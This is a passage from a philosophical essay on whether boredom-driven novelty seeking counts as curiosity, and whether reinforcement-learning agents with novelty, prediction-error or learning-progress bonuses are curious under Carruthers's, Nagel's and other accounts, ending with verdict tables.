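"What is there?" is too easy to answer. Some questions need only one example, such as Haziza's question of where to buy an Italian newspaper, which a single shop would answer. Others need a full list, such as who came to the party. If "What is on television?" needs only one example, the first channel answers it. On Carruthers's account, curiosity ends once the person learns or comes to believe one of the answers, so the man's curiosity should end at the first click, but he keeps clicking.

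If answering the question takes the full list, a printed guide would answer it in a minute, but a bored man who has read the guide is still bored. He may also stop at the fourth channel, without seeing the rest, because it is showing a good film. So one reading of the question predicts that he will stop too early, and the other predicts that he will stop at the wrong place.

The narrower question "What is on that I would enjoy?" fits the viewer's behaviour better, since he stops when he finds something he enjoys. But he wants the answer as a means to something else, as a sick person wants to know whether the pharmacy is open in order to get medicine. Once he has the answer, he still has to watch the film to get the enjoyment he wanted.

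Perhaps a bored man flicking through television channels has a series of small questions. He wonders what is on the next channel, finds out, and wonders about the one after that. This would explain why he keeps clicking, and some people probably do flick through channels this way. But each question is a case of specific curiosity, with its own unknown and its own answer. Someone who had spent the day at a carnival could have the same series of questions, so the man's boredom would explain why he picked up the remote control but not why he keeps clicking.

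The general question also doesn't help him decide where to look. *Wondering and Epistemic Desires* suggests that understanding a question means knowing what would count as an answer to it. A poker player who wonders which card her opponent drew knows that "the ace of spades" would be a complete answer and "the ace of spades or the queen of hearts" a partial one. Anything the man sees would count as an answer to "What is there?", so he has no reason to prefer one channel to another.

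The question about the book is a better candidate for curiosity because it concerns one book. The reader could not learn what is in this book from another one, however good, so the reader's curiosity is vague but still specific. "What is there?" is a weaker candidate because it has no particular subject, not because it is vague.

### Curiosity about a thing, and curiosity to do something

Another way to defend diversive curiosity is to deny that curiosity needs a question. Dover (2023), in *Two Kinds of Curiosity*, argues that the leading philosophical models fail to capture what she calls *erotic curiosity*. It is directed at something that matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually, and Dover explains it by analogy with Plato's account of love in the *Symposium*. Someone newly in love, for instance, may want to know the other person without having a list of questions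 whose answers would fully satisfy that desire.

If Dover is right, a bored person's lack of a question doesn't by itself mean they aren't curious. It doesn't follow that boredom is a kind of curiosity, because Dover's inquirer is interested in a particular object and the bored person hasn't found one yet. Someone in love is also especially unwilling to accept a substitute for the person they love.

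Vazard has written about interest, a related state. A person interested in gardens keeps going back to them to learn more. So an interest, like boredom, may have no final answer. But an interest has a subject and can grow as the person learns, whereas enough excitement of any kind ends boredom.

Haziza proposes to explain curiosity about objects as a desire to know. On this account, being curious about a game means being curious about some question concerning it or, in a looser version, wanting to know *something* about it. The looser version doesn't limit how broad the subject can be, so one could want to know something about sport, or about the world. The woman who would gladly learn about moss or bridges then counts as curious even if she hasn't formed a question.

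This raises a problem, because a desire to know something about the world would end with the first trivial fact. To avoid that, we would have to say that she wants a certain amount of knowledge, as a hungry person wants more than a crumb. Her curiosity would then end when she had learned enough, rather than when she found a particular answer. That gives up part of the question-directed account, though many people would still call her curious.

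Haziza's main argument concerns being curious *to do* something, a phrase that philosophers of curiosity had neglected. On Haziza's analysis, a person is curious to do something when there is some question whose answer they want to learn by doing it. "I'm curious to meet the new neighbour" sounds natural, while "I'm curious to go to sleep" sounds odd unless the speaker has strange and memorable experiences every night, and so has something to find out by sleeping.

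A person can want the same experience out of curiosity or for pleasure. Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting, sees it, and a few days later wants to see it again because it gave her pleasure. She is curious only the first time, because by the second she knows what it looks like. If she then learns that the painting alludes to a famous one, she may become curious to see it a third time.

Some novelty seeking passes this test. One of Haziza's examples is a food writer who was curious to try a chocolate panna cotta, mostly because she craved every kind of panna cotta and had never had a chocolate one. The craving alone would have been a desire for pleasure, but because the chocolate version was new to her, she could also learn what it was like. By the same reasoning, a person may be curious to make a first parachute jump but needs another motive for the fiftieth, unless something about it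 is new. A rule that no sensation seeking counts as curiosity would therefore be too strict.

This applies less well to a bored person who wants any change at all. "I was bored, so I was curious to watch television" sounds wrong, although "I was curious to see what was on" sounds fine. Such sentences are evidence about what English speakers mean by "curious", and Haziza finds the same construction in French and Hebrew. They suggest that people who call someone curious normally imply that there is something the person wants to know, but they can't show what goes on in a bored person's mind.

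### Curiosity as a craving for the new

An older tradition uses the word differently. McMullin (2025) explains in *Curiouser and Curiouser* that the philosopher Martin Heidegger treated restless novelty-hunting as the central case of curiosity. The German word, *Neugier*, literally means a craving for the new. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger describes curious people as wanting only to see and to have seen. As soon as something comes into view, they look towards the next thing. He wrote elsewhere that whatever they are curious about ultimately means nothing to them.

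Heidegger's model example of curiosity is very close to diversive exploration, which Berlyne refused to call curiosity. Before him, Seneca objected to collecting knowledge that had no connection with meaning, and Augustine and Aquinas thought that curiosity perverted the natural desire to know into a craving for gossip and spectacle.

Heidegger's curious person, however, is also avoiding the discovery that nothing settles in advance who they must be. Heidegger thought profound boredom was valuable because it confronts people with this fact. In Berlyne's account, by contrast, boredom is a shortage of stimulation that some excitement can relieve. Heidegger also describes curiosity as a kind of knowing, though people pursue it only in order to *have* known. His curious person therefore keeps some connection with knowledge, which the man watching a film for the third time may lack.

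Some of the older examples are cases of specific curiosity. Plutarch complained about people who want to hear about other people's troubles and want the news "hot and fresh". A neighbour who is desperate to know whether the couple next door are separating has a definite question, and no other gossip would answer it. Plutarch objects to what she wants to know and to the malice behind it.

In McMullin's view, curiosity can be a virtue, but this requires patience, humility and courage. Patience lets an inquirer commit to a line of inquiry long enough to understand something. She therefore uses "curiosity" for both the restless and the persistent kind, and distinguishes them by their worth.

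The tradition is good evidence that serious writers have long used "curiosity" for novelty-hunting, so the word's history alone can't justify excluding the diversive kind. But it is poor evidence about whether diversive and specific curiosity share a motive, because these writers were judging ways of living, not comparing what people do when they are bored with what they do when they have a question.

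### Words and mechanisms

Much of the dispute is over what to call novelty seeking. Berlyne and Inan could agree about what triggers it, what ends it and how it differs from wanting an answer, though only Inan calls it a kind of curiosity. Phillips goes further and argues that curiosity has no essence and that different times and places have different curiosities. He cites the critic Brian Dillon, who doubts that an artist at work in her studio and a jealous lover left alone with a partner's diary could have the same feeling.

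A choice of words can still do practical harm. If a questionnaire scores wanting answers and wanting excitement out of ten each, then adds the two scores up as "curiosity", a person with scores of 9 and 1 gets the same total as a person with scores of 1 and 9. If a researcher then found that curiosity did not predict success at school, the reason might only be that the total mixed two groups of people. This is a good reason to keep the scores separate, whatever they are called.

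The dispute is substantive when it is about whether one process produces both kinds of behaviour. *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* proposes that novelty seeking underlies both curiosity and creativity, and that a person's state of mind determines how it appears. If this is right, a bored person and a person with a question may be acting on the same tendency in different states of mind, and a definition of curiosity that included only one of them would split that tendency in two.

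Spielberger and Starr also gave the two kinds of exploration a common source. As McNary describes their theory, a curiosity drive and an anxiety drive work together. When things are dull and anxiety is low, people explore diversively. When things are moderately novel or complex and anxiety is low to moderate, they explore specifically. Too much arousal makes them withdraw. Diversive exploration draws on the curiosity drive in this theory, which is a reason to call it curiosity that Berlyne's theory doesn't provide.

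Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, reject the novelty-seeking model. They argue that its concept of novelty is so broad that it lumps distinct things together, and that there is stronger evidence for triggers that signal a chance of useful learning. If they are right, a bored person is curious only to the extent that boredom makes them look for something to learn.

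Experiments on boredom give mixed evidence about whether diversive curiosity is curiosity. Geana and colleagues' guessing games suggest that boredom is partly a desire to learn, but this explanation fits less well for the bored people who gave themselves electric shocks. Someone might take a first shock to find out what it feels like, but after a few more, the person probably wants only the stimulation.

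A more direct test would offer bored people something to learn and something merely lively. Suppose that after a varied hour, people will do enough dull work to earn four minutes of facts about an unfamiliar subject and four minutes of favourite songs. Others spend the hour in a bare room. If they then work for eight minutes of facts and still only four of songs, monotony has increased their desire for knowledge. If they work for eight minutes of each, it has increased their desire for stimulation. The facts would have to be about as lively as the songs for a fair comparison.

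The first result would favour counting Day's diversive curiosity as curiosity, even though it is not directed at a question. The second would support Berlyne's view. One could still use the word "curiosity" for an appetite for stimulation, but it would then lose its usual implication that a curious person wants to know something.

Why we exclude diversive curiosity affects what else we exclude. If curiosity requires a question, a woman who wants to learn about either moss or bridges isn't curious until she settles on a question. If it requires only a desire for knowledge, she is already curious, but a man who would be content to rewatch a film he has seen twice is not.

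## Whether the exclusion reaches bonus-driven agents

A bored man who would be content to rewatch a film he has seen twice wants stimulation, and there is a good case for saying that he isn't curious. It is tempting to reach the same verdict on an agent that pursues novelty bonuses, by the following argument:

1. Diversive curiosity is not curiosity.
2. Bonus-driven agents have only diversive curiosity.
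3. Therefore, bonus-driven agents are not curious.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "diversive" means the same thing in each. But "diversive" can mean that a motive relieves boredom, that it has no particular object, or merely that it is not specific curiosity, and each meaning produces a different argument.

### Relieving boredom

The first premise is strongest if "diversive curiosity" means what Day meant by it, because then nothing the bored man could learn would give him what he wants.

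So the second premise is false of standard agents, because their bonuses include no drive that grows as stimulation runs short. The argument would apply to an agent designed to keep its stimulation at a set level, but designers don't usually build bonuses that way.

The standard agents' lack of boredom doesn't show that they are curious. A robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction at random isn't bored, but it isn't curious either. A critic could say that the agents are further from curiosity than the bored man, whose discomfort drives him to look around. But that is a new argument, and the case against calling bored people curious doesn't support it.

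### Having no particular object

A motive could instead be diversive because it isn't directed at anything in particular. On this definition, the first premise is much more doubtful, because it holds only if curiosity requires a question. The woman who would be glad to learn about moss or bridges would then not count as curious.

The second premise is true of count-based agents. Such an agent goes to particular rooms only for their novelty bonus, and another room with an equally large bonus would do just as well. The premise also holds for agents that use random network distillation, because their bonus measures novelty even though it is calculated as a prediction error.

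Agents with a forward model are harder to classify. If an agent's model has learned that the doors in a building open onto offices, and the agent opens one onto a swimming pool, the resulting error is about what lies behind that particular door. The man flicking through channels had no expectation about the snooker that could be wrong in this way.

A critic will reply that the forward model makes predictions about particular things, but the policy responds only to the total prediction error, so an equal error about wallpaper would affect it in the same way.

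Adding the novelty bonus to other rewards can't be what disqualifies the agent, because people also weigh curiosity against hunger or fear. The critic's better point is that, after the surprise, the agent assigns a high value to the place with the pool but isn't still trying to find out why an office building has one. A planner whose predictors disagree about a closed door has a stronger claim to curiosity, because it has rival predictions about that door before it looks.

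Count-based agents can be satisfied by things that teach them nothing, as in Viteri and colleagues' proof about the machine with the alarm. Even for these agents, that is a stronger reason for exclusion than the lack of a particular object. So a critic could replace the first premise with the claim that a motive isn't curiosity if things that teach nothing can satisfy it.

That version also excludes a prediction-error agent that keeps watching a randomly changing television, but not an agent rewarded for learning progress, which earns a reward only when its predictions improve. To exclude that agent, the critic would have to go back to requiring a particular object.

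### Everything that isn't specific

In its broadest sense, "diversive" covers every motive for exploring other than specific curiosity, so the second premise means only that bonus-driven agents lack specific curiosity. This is well supported, since no standard bonus makes an agent seek one missing piece of information and stop when it finds it. But calling the agents diversive adds nothing to this claim.

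The first premise is now that all curiosity is specific, a much broader claim than that bored people aren't curious. It excludes the curiosity of the woman who likes moss and bridges, and perhaps the erotic curiosity that Dover describes. Neither involves boredom, so evidence about boredom can't support the premise.

Defining curiosity as the specific kind would make the conclusion true, but the conclusion would then mean only that the agents lack specific curiosity.

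| Meaning of "diversive" | Is diversive curiosity excluded from curiosity? | Do bonus-driven agents have only this kind? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving boredom | Probably | No, for standard bonuses | The argument doesn't reach them |
| Having no particular object | Only if curiosity requires a question | Count-based agents do; prediction-error agents are disputed | Count-based agents are excluded if the first answer is yes |
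| Anything but specific curiosity | Only if all curiosity is specific | Yes, but this only repeats that they lack the specific kind | The verdict depends on the definition |

The argument sounds convincing because the first premise brings to mind a bored person and the second brings to mind a formula that rewards anything unfamiliar. Accounts of curiosity that don't start from Berlyne's distinction can help us decide whether the agents are curious.

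### Carruthers's motoric theory

The philosopher Peter Carruthers used to hold that curiosity is an attitude towards a question. His *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) tried to explain how cats and rats could be curious without being aware of their own minds. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* goes further and drops the question from the account.

The newer paper is almost certainly by Carruthers, although the manuscript on the University of Maryland's website has no author's name and discusses him in the third person. He works at Maryland, and the manuscript identifies its author's own 2025 book only by the number of words in the title and subtitle, three and five, which fits his *Explaining our Actions: A Critique of Common-Sense Theorizing* (2025).

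The paper argues that even simple questions are too demanding for some animals. A young rat in a new maze runs up and down the corridors, sniffing in the corners, and its interest fades gradually. If the rat were curious about the question "What is around here?", the first corner would answer it. To explain why the rat keeps exploring, the question would have to be something like "What are the main landmarks, in enough detail for me to find my way?" It is hard to believe that a rat has such a complicated question in mind, and even harder to believe that a bee does.

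On the motoric theory, curiosity begins with a signal of ignorance. Suppose a chimpanzee hears the second-ranking male of her group threaten the top male. One group of neurons represents a win for the challenger, another represents a win for the top male, and each inhibits the other. If either group's activity reaches a threshold, she has a prediction and loses interest. When the two are closely matched, a third group, which represents ignorance, may reach threshold first. Carruthers thinks such a signal can work even if the animal has no concept of knowledge or of its own mind.

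If the outcome matters to her, the signal directly prompts her to look up and watch. Her brain also predicts and evaluates what watching will lead to, which makes it seem attractive. She can weigh that attraction against other things she values, such as staying away from a fight. Learning who is winning is rewarding, and as she learns, the signal weakens and her urge to watch fades.

Carruthers thinks it adds nothing to the explanation to say that the chimpanzee implicitly asks, through its behaviour, who will win. Curiosity aims at knowledge as hunger aims at nutrients. A hungry animal may simply want to eat the thing in front of it, and eating it nourishes the animal.

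If this theory is right, lacking a question doesn't by itself disqualify an agent. The paper never discusses artificial agents, so any conclusion about them must be inferred from its conditions: a signal of ignorance, some relevance to the creature's concerns, an urge to investigate that follows directly, and learning that is rewarding.

Count-based agents probably fail. A count guides investigation and is a rough sign of ignorance, but it can change while the agent's ignorance stays the same. For example, the bonus for an unfamiliar flag falls on the second day although the agent knows no more about it. The agent also earns its reward for encountering something, whether or not it learns anything. Carruthers mentions animals that wander at random and learn from anything novel, which are the nearest thing in the paper to a count-based agent. He contrasts them with animals that search for particular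 information, but doesn't say whether the wanderers are curious.

A forward model's error is a better signal of ignorance, because it is large when the agent doesn't know what will happen and shrinks as the agent learns. But in the motoric theory, the reward comes from a reduction in this signal, whereas a prediction-error agent is rewarded for the error itself.

An agent rewarded for learning progress, such as Schmidhuber's second design of 1991, therefore fits the theory better. A planner with several predictors matches another part of the theory, because its predictors can disagree before it acts, much as the chimpanzee's two groups of neurons compete before she looks up.

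None of these agents has concerns the way the chimpanzee does. Pathak and colleagues' learned features are a crude substitute, because they discard whatever has nothing to do with the agent's actions. But they don't distinguish an unexpected door that could lead to the exit from one that couldn't. A designer might be able to separate the two by giving more weight to prediction errors that affect the agent's other rewards.

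The theory also requires that investigation *seem good* to the creature. Carruthers treats seeming good as a representation of value that makes different options comparable, and an agent's value estimates do something similar. Anyone who thinks that things can seem good only to a creature with feelings will reject this comparison, but would then have to exclude every agent, whatever its bonus.

An agent that acts only because its stimulation is below a set level fails for a simpler reason, since a lack of stimulation does not signal ignorance. Ady and colleagues' target-seeking agent has the direct urge to investigate, and its inability to represent a question no longer counts against it. But it has a perfect map of the grid, so it has no ignorance to signal.

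### Nagel's appetite for surprise

In *Natural curiosity* (2023), the philosopher Jennifer Nagel argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, and she uses reinforcement learning to explain how an animal without a concept of knowledge could have that desire. She says that creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations, so surprise is a good sign that we have just learned something. If surprise works as a reward, an animal that seeks it will tend to gain knowledge, and it only needs to be able to feel surprise.

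She compares this with thirst. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in ion concentration and make an animal want to drink. The purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated, not to produce a certain concentration in the forebrain. Likewise, the brain detects surprise, but the purpose of curiosity is to gain knowledge. Either signal can mislead, as when a disease disrupts thirst or an illusion surprises someone into a false belief.

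The formula for a prediction-error bonus has no term for knowledge, but on this view that is no objection to it. Nagel calls Pathak and colleagues' agents curious, and her lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023) refers to several types of "artificial curiosity". In a footnote to the longer paper, she says that she attributes mental states to artificial agents for simplicity, and that readers who think only living things can have them may treat the agents as models.

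Nagel's account still excludes some successful learners. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from wins, draws and losses, gets no reward for exploring, but Nagel argues that it *knows* the best move in many positions. Slightly different opponents would expose a lucky guess during training, so the program's settled rankings of moves are there because they are right. Yet she says it has no curiosity at all. An agent can therefore gain knowledge without being curious, just as a hungry animal that only wants to eat can learn where food is.

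Without curiosity, MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about 4,700. An agent that acts at random reaches the first key about once in 500,000 attempts. Nagel thinks nature is more like this game than like chess, because food and mates are rare among many other signals. Animals that enjoy learning will already have useful skills when an opportunity arises.

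The results show that a bonus can do part of what Nagel says curiosity does. They are weaker evidence that the two are the same kind of state, because a count-based bonus also works on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and her theory fits count-based agents less well. She mentions visit counts as a way to guide exploration, best suited to small, predictable environments, then turns to surprise. Her example of the difference between novelty and surprise is television static. Each frame is new, but she says it doesn't surprise us because we had no particular expectation of it.

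This is also a problem for prediction-error bonuses. A predictor always makes some prediction, even when it has no idea what is coming. On a screen of 100 randomly black or white dots, each dot has the same lasting squared error as a fair coin, 0.25, for a total of 25 per frame. An agent that predicts pixels therefore receives a large and lasting bonus for something Nagel says isn't surprising. Her "surprise" seems to require an expectation definite enough to be wrong, and the usual bonus formula has no such requirement.

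Nagel recognizes that these agents can get stuck on coin flips and randomly changing channels, which she describes as curiosity traps, and she asks how animals avoid them. One suggestion is that animals have few ways of producing random events. Another is that an agent that counts future rewards will give up a small surprise now for the chance of larger ones later. Learning something general about the world creates new expectations that later events can violate, while watching a coin toss does not.

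In one experiment, Hsee and Ruan left people alone for four minutes with pens that might give a mild electric shock, and told them they could click the pens to pass the time. Red stickers marked pens that always gave a shock, green stickers marked pens that never did, and yellow stickers marked a mixture of the two. People clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones.

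Boredom may well explain why the participants clicked at all, but it doesn't easily explain why they preferred yellow, since alternating between red and green would also have given them variety. Each yellow pen had a property they could discover, and Nagel points out that what they discovered would still be true of the pen afterwards. The clicking thus seems to have begun as a way to pass the time and become a series of small investigations.

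Nagel also concedes that people sometimes get stuck flicking through channels, which bears on the first premise of the exclusion argument. Berlyne would say that a man who does this out of boredom is not curious. On Nagel's account, he could be curious but stuck, as long as each new channel surprises him a little. A prediction-error agent in front of a changing television would be in the same position. The man who rewatches a familiar film gets no surprise from it, so both accounts exclude him.

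Whether this is convincing depends on how often a signal can mislead and still be a sign of knowledge. We still call it thirst when a sick person's thirst no longer tracks the body's need for water. Similarly, an agent trained in games where error usually leads to learning might still be curious when it meets a television. But if an agent had only ever encountered the television, its errors would never have led to learning, and it is hard to see why we should call its pursuit of them a desire for knowledge.

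Rewarding improvement avoids the problem only if the algorithm compares errors about the same thing. Nagel quotes a warning from the researchers Oudeyer and Kaplan about a robot that turns from a leaf fluttering in the wind to a white wall. If its error was 0.9 for the leaf and is 0 for the wall, subtracting one from the other gives an improvement of 0.9, although the robot has learned nothing. An agent rewarded for correctly measured learning progress satisfies Nagel's account at least as well as one rewarded for error, and comes closer to satisfying Carruthers's.

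Nagel and Carruthers disagree about whether curiosity requires that ignorance be relevant. Nagel doubts that the people with the pens cared about pens, or that octopuses have any goal that explains their interest in plastic toys, which they explored equally often whether they were hungry or full. She also describes someone who has promised not to open a sealed envelope. After three days on the hall table the envelope looks the same, yet the person has grown more curious about what is in it. Nagel is criticizing Carruthers's earlier account, but the motoric theory keeps the relevance requirement. If she is right, caring as much about wallpaper as about doors doesn't make an agent less curious.

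### Rats and infants

A criterion that excludes the agents may exclude some animals too. Rats that have just explored one branch of a maze tend to take the other when an experimenter puts them back at the fork. When both branches quickly lead to the same place, the preference largely disappears, so the rats seem to want the less familiar place rather than a different turn. A count-based agent would behave the same way.

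Other findings about rats don't separate the two either. When hungry rats were put back in a cage with fresh bedding, they explored the bedding before eating food in plain view, and rats have crossed an electrified floor to reach a new area. A count-based agent would do the same if its bonus had enough weight. Gruaz and colleagues cite evidence that rats prefer mazes with complex structures, but a complex maze may simply have more places to visit, each with its own bonus.

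Someone who excludes count-based agents for not caring what they find therefore has some reason to exclude the rat in the maze. They could reply that the rat's behaviour has a different cause, such as a signal of ignorance. That may be true, but the evidence Carruthers cites for a shared mechanism behind curiosity and other rewards comes from primates, and he says he knows of no evidence that the mechanism in insects is at all similar.

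A better answer is to judge whether each episode of exploration is curious, rather than whether a species is. A rat could run through a maze only because the corridors are unfamiliar and, an hour later, sniff at a strange object to find out what it is. Excluding the first episode from curiosity wouldn't mean that rats are never curious. But a standard agent uses the same bonus formula in every episode, so whatever excludes one of its episodes excludes them all.

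Monkeys are easier to distinguish from count-based agents. Wang and Hayden found that rhesus monkeys would give up juice for useless information about chance outcomes. The amount was proportional to the information they gained, and highest when the chances were close to 50–50. A count-based bonus doesn't depend on the chances.

Infants differ from both standard agents. They pay most attention to events that are moderately hard to predict, and tend to look away from very simple or very complex ones. A prediction-error agent would prefer the least predictable event. An agent rewarded for learning progress would come closest to the infants, because it has little to learn from very simple events and can make no progress on hopelessly complex ones. A defender of the exclusion can use these differences to accept infants and reject the two standard agents, but would find it harder to reject the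 learning-progress agent this way.

The exclusion would be harder to defend if curiosity required concepts or language, because it would then cover infants as well as the agents. Inan can accept this more easily than most, since he has a separate category of "instinctive" curiosity. Someone who denied that infants were curious in any sense would have to find another motive for their behaviour, and would lose one of the cases that people normally use to explain what curiosity is.

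A similar dispute concerns whether reinforcement-learning agents really learn. Bringsjord and colleagues say they don't, because they can't explicitly justify what they supposedly know. The philosopher Cameron Buckner replies that by this standard, children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects. Nagel uses Buckner's reply to defend the claim that agents can have knowledge. The reply also gives a reason not to set the standard for curiosity so high that only articulate adults meet it.

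Gottlieb, Oudeyer and Lopes describe curiosity as a family of mechanisms, highly sophisticated in humans but with roots in simpler systems found in many animals. On this view, an agent could have one of these mechanisms and lack the others. Saying which mechanism a count-based agent lacks is then more informative than saying it isn't curious. A rat could share a simple mechanism with the agent and have others that the agent lacks.

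### Verdicts by account and type of agent

In the table below, *own* marks a judgement the authors make themselves, and *inferred* marks one that follows from their conditions. "Boredom-driven" refers to an agent whose drive grows when its stimulation falls below a set level. This excludes Yu and colleagues' agent, which, despite its name, is closer to an agent rewarded for learning progress. "Target-seeking" refers to Ady and colleagues' agent in the grid.

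| Account | Count-based | Prediction-error | Boredom-driven | Target-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlyne: unease at missing information | No (inferred) | Doubtful: surprise can arouse curiosity, but the agent isn't trying to resolve it (inferred) | No: its exploration is diversive (inferred) | No: it lacks no information (inferred) |
| Inan: conceptual curiosity | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No: it has a place to reach, not an idea of something unknown (inferred) |
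| Question-directed accounts | No (inferred) | No, unless the forward model's expectations amount to a question (inferred) | No (inferred) | No: it has a location, not a question (inferred) |
| Ady and colleagues: specific curiosity | No (own) | No (own) | No (inferred) | Partly: it has three of the five properties (own) |
| Motoric theory | Probably not (inferred) | Partly: it has a signal of ignorance, but its reward is for error, not learning (inferred) | No (inferred) | No: it has no ignorance to signal (inferred) |
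| Nagel: appetite for surprise | Doubtful: novelty need not be surprising (inferred) | Yes, though it can get stuck in traps (own) | Only if the stimulation it seeks is surprise (inferred) | No: nothing surprises it (inferred) |
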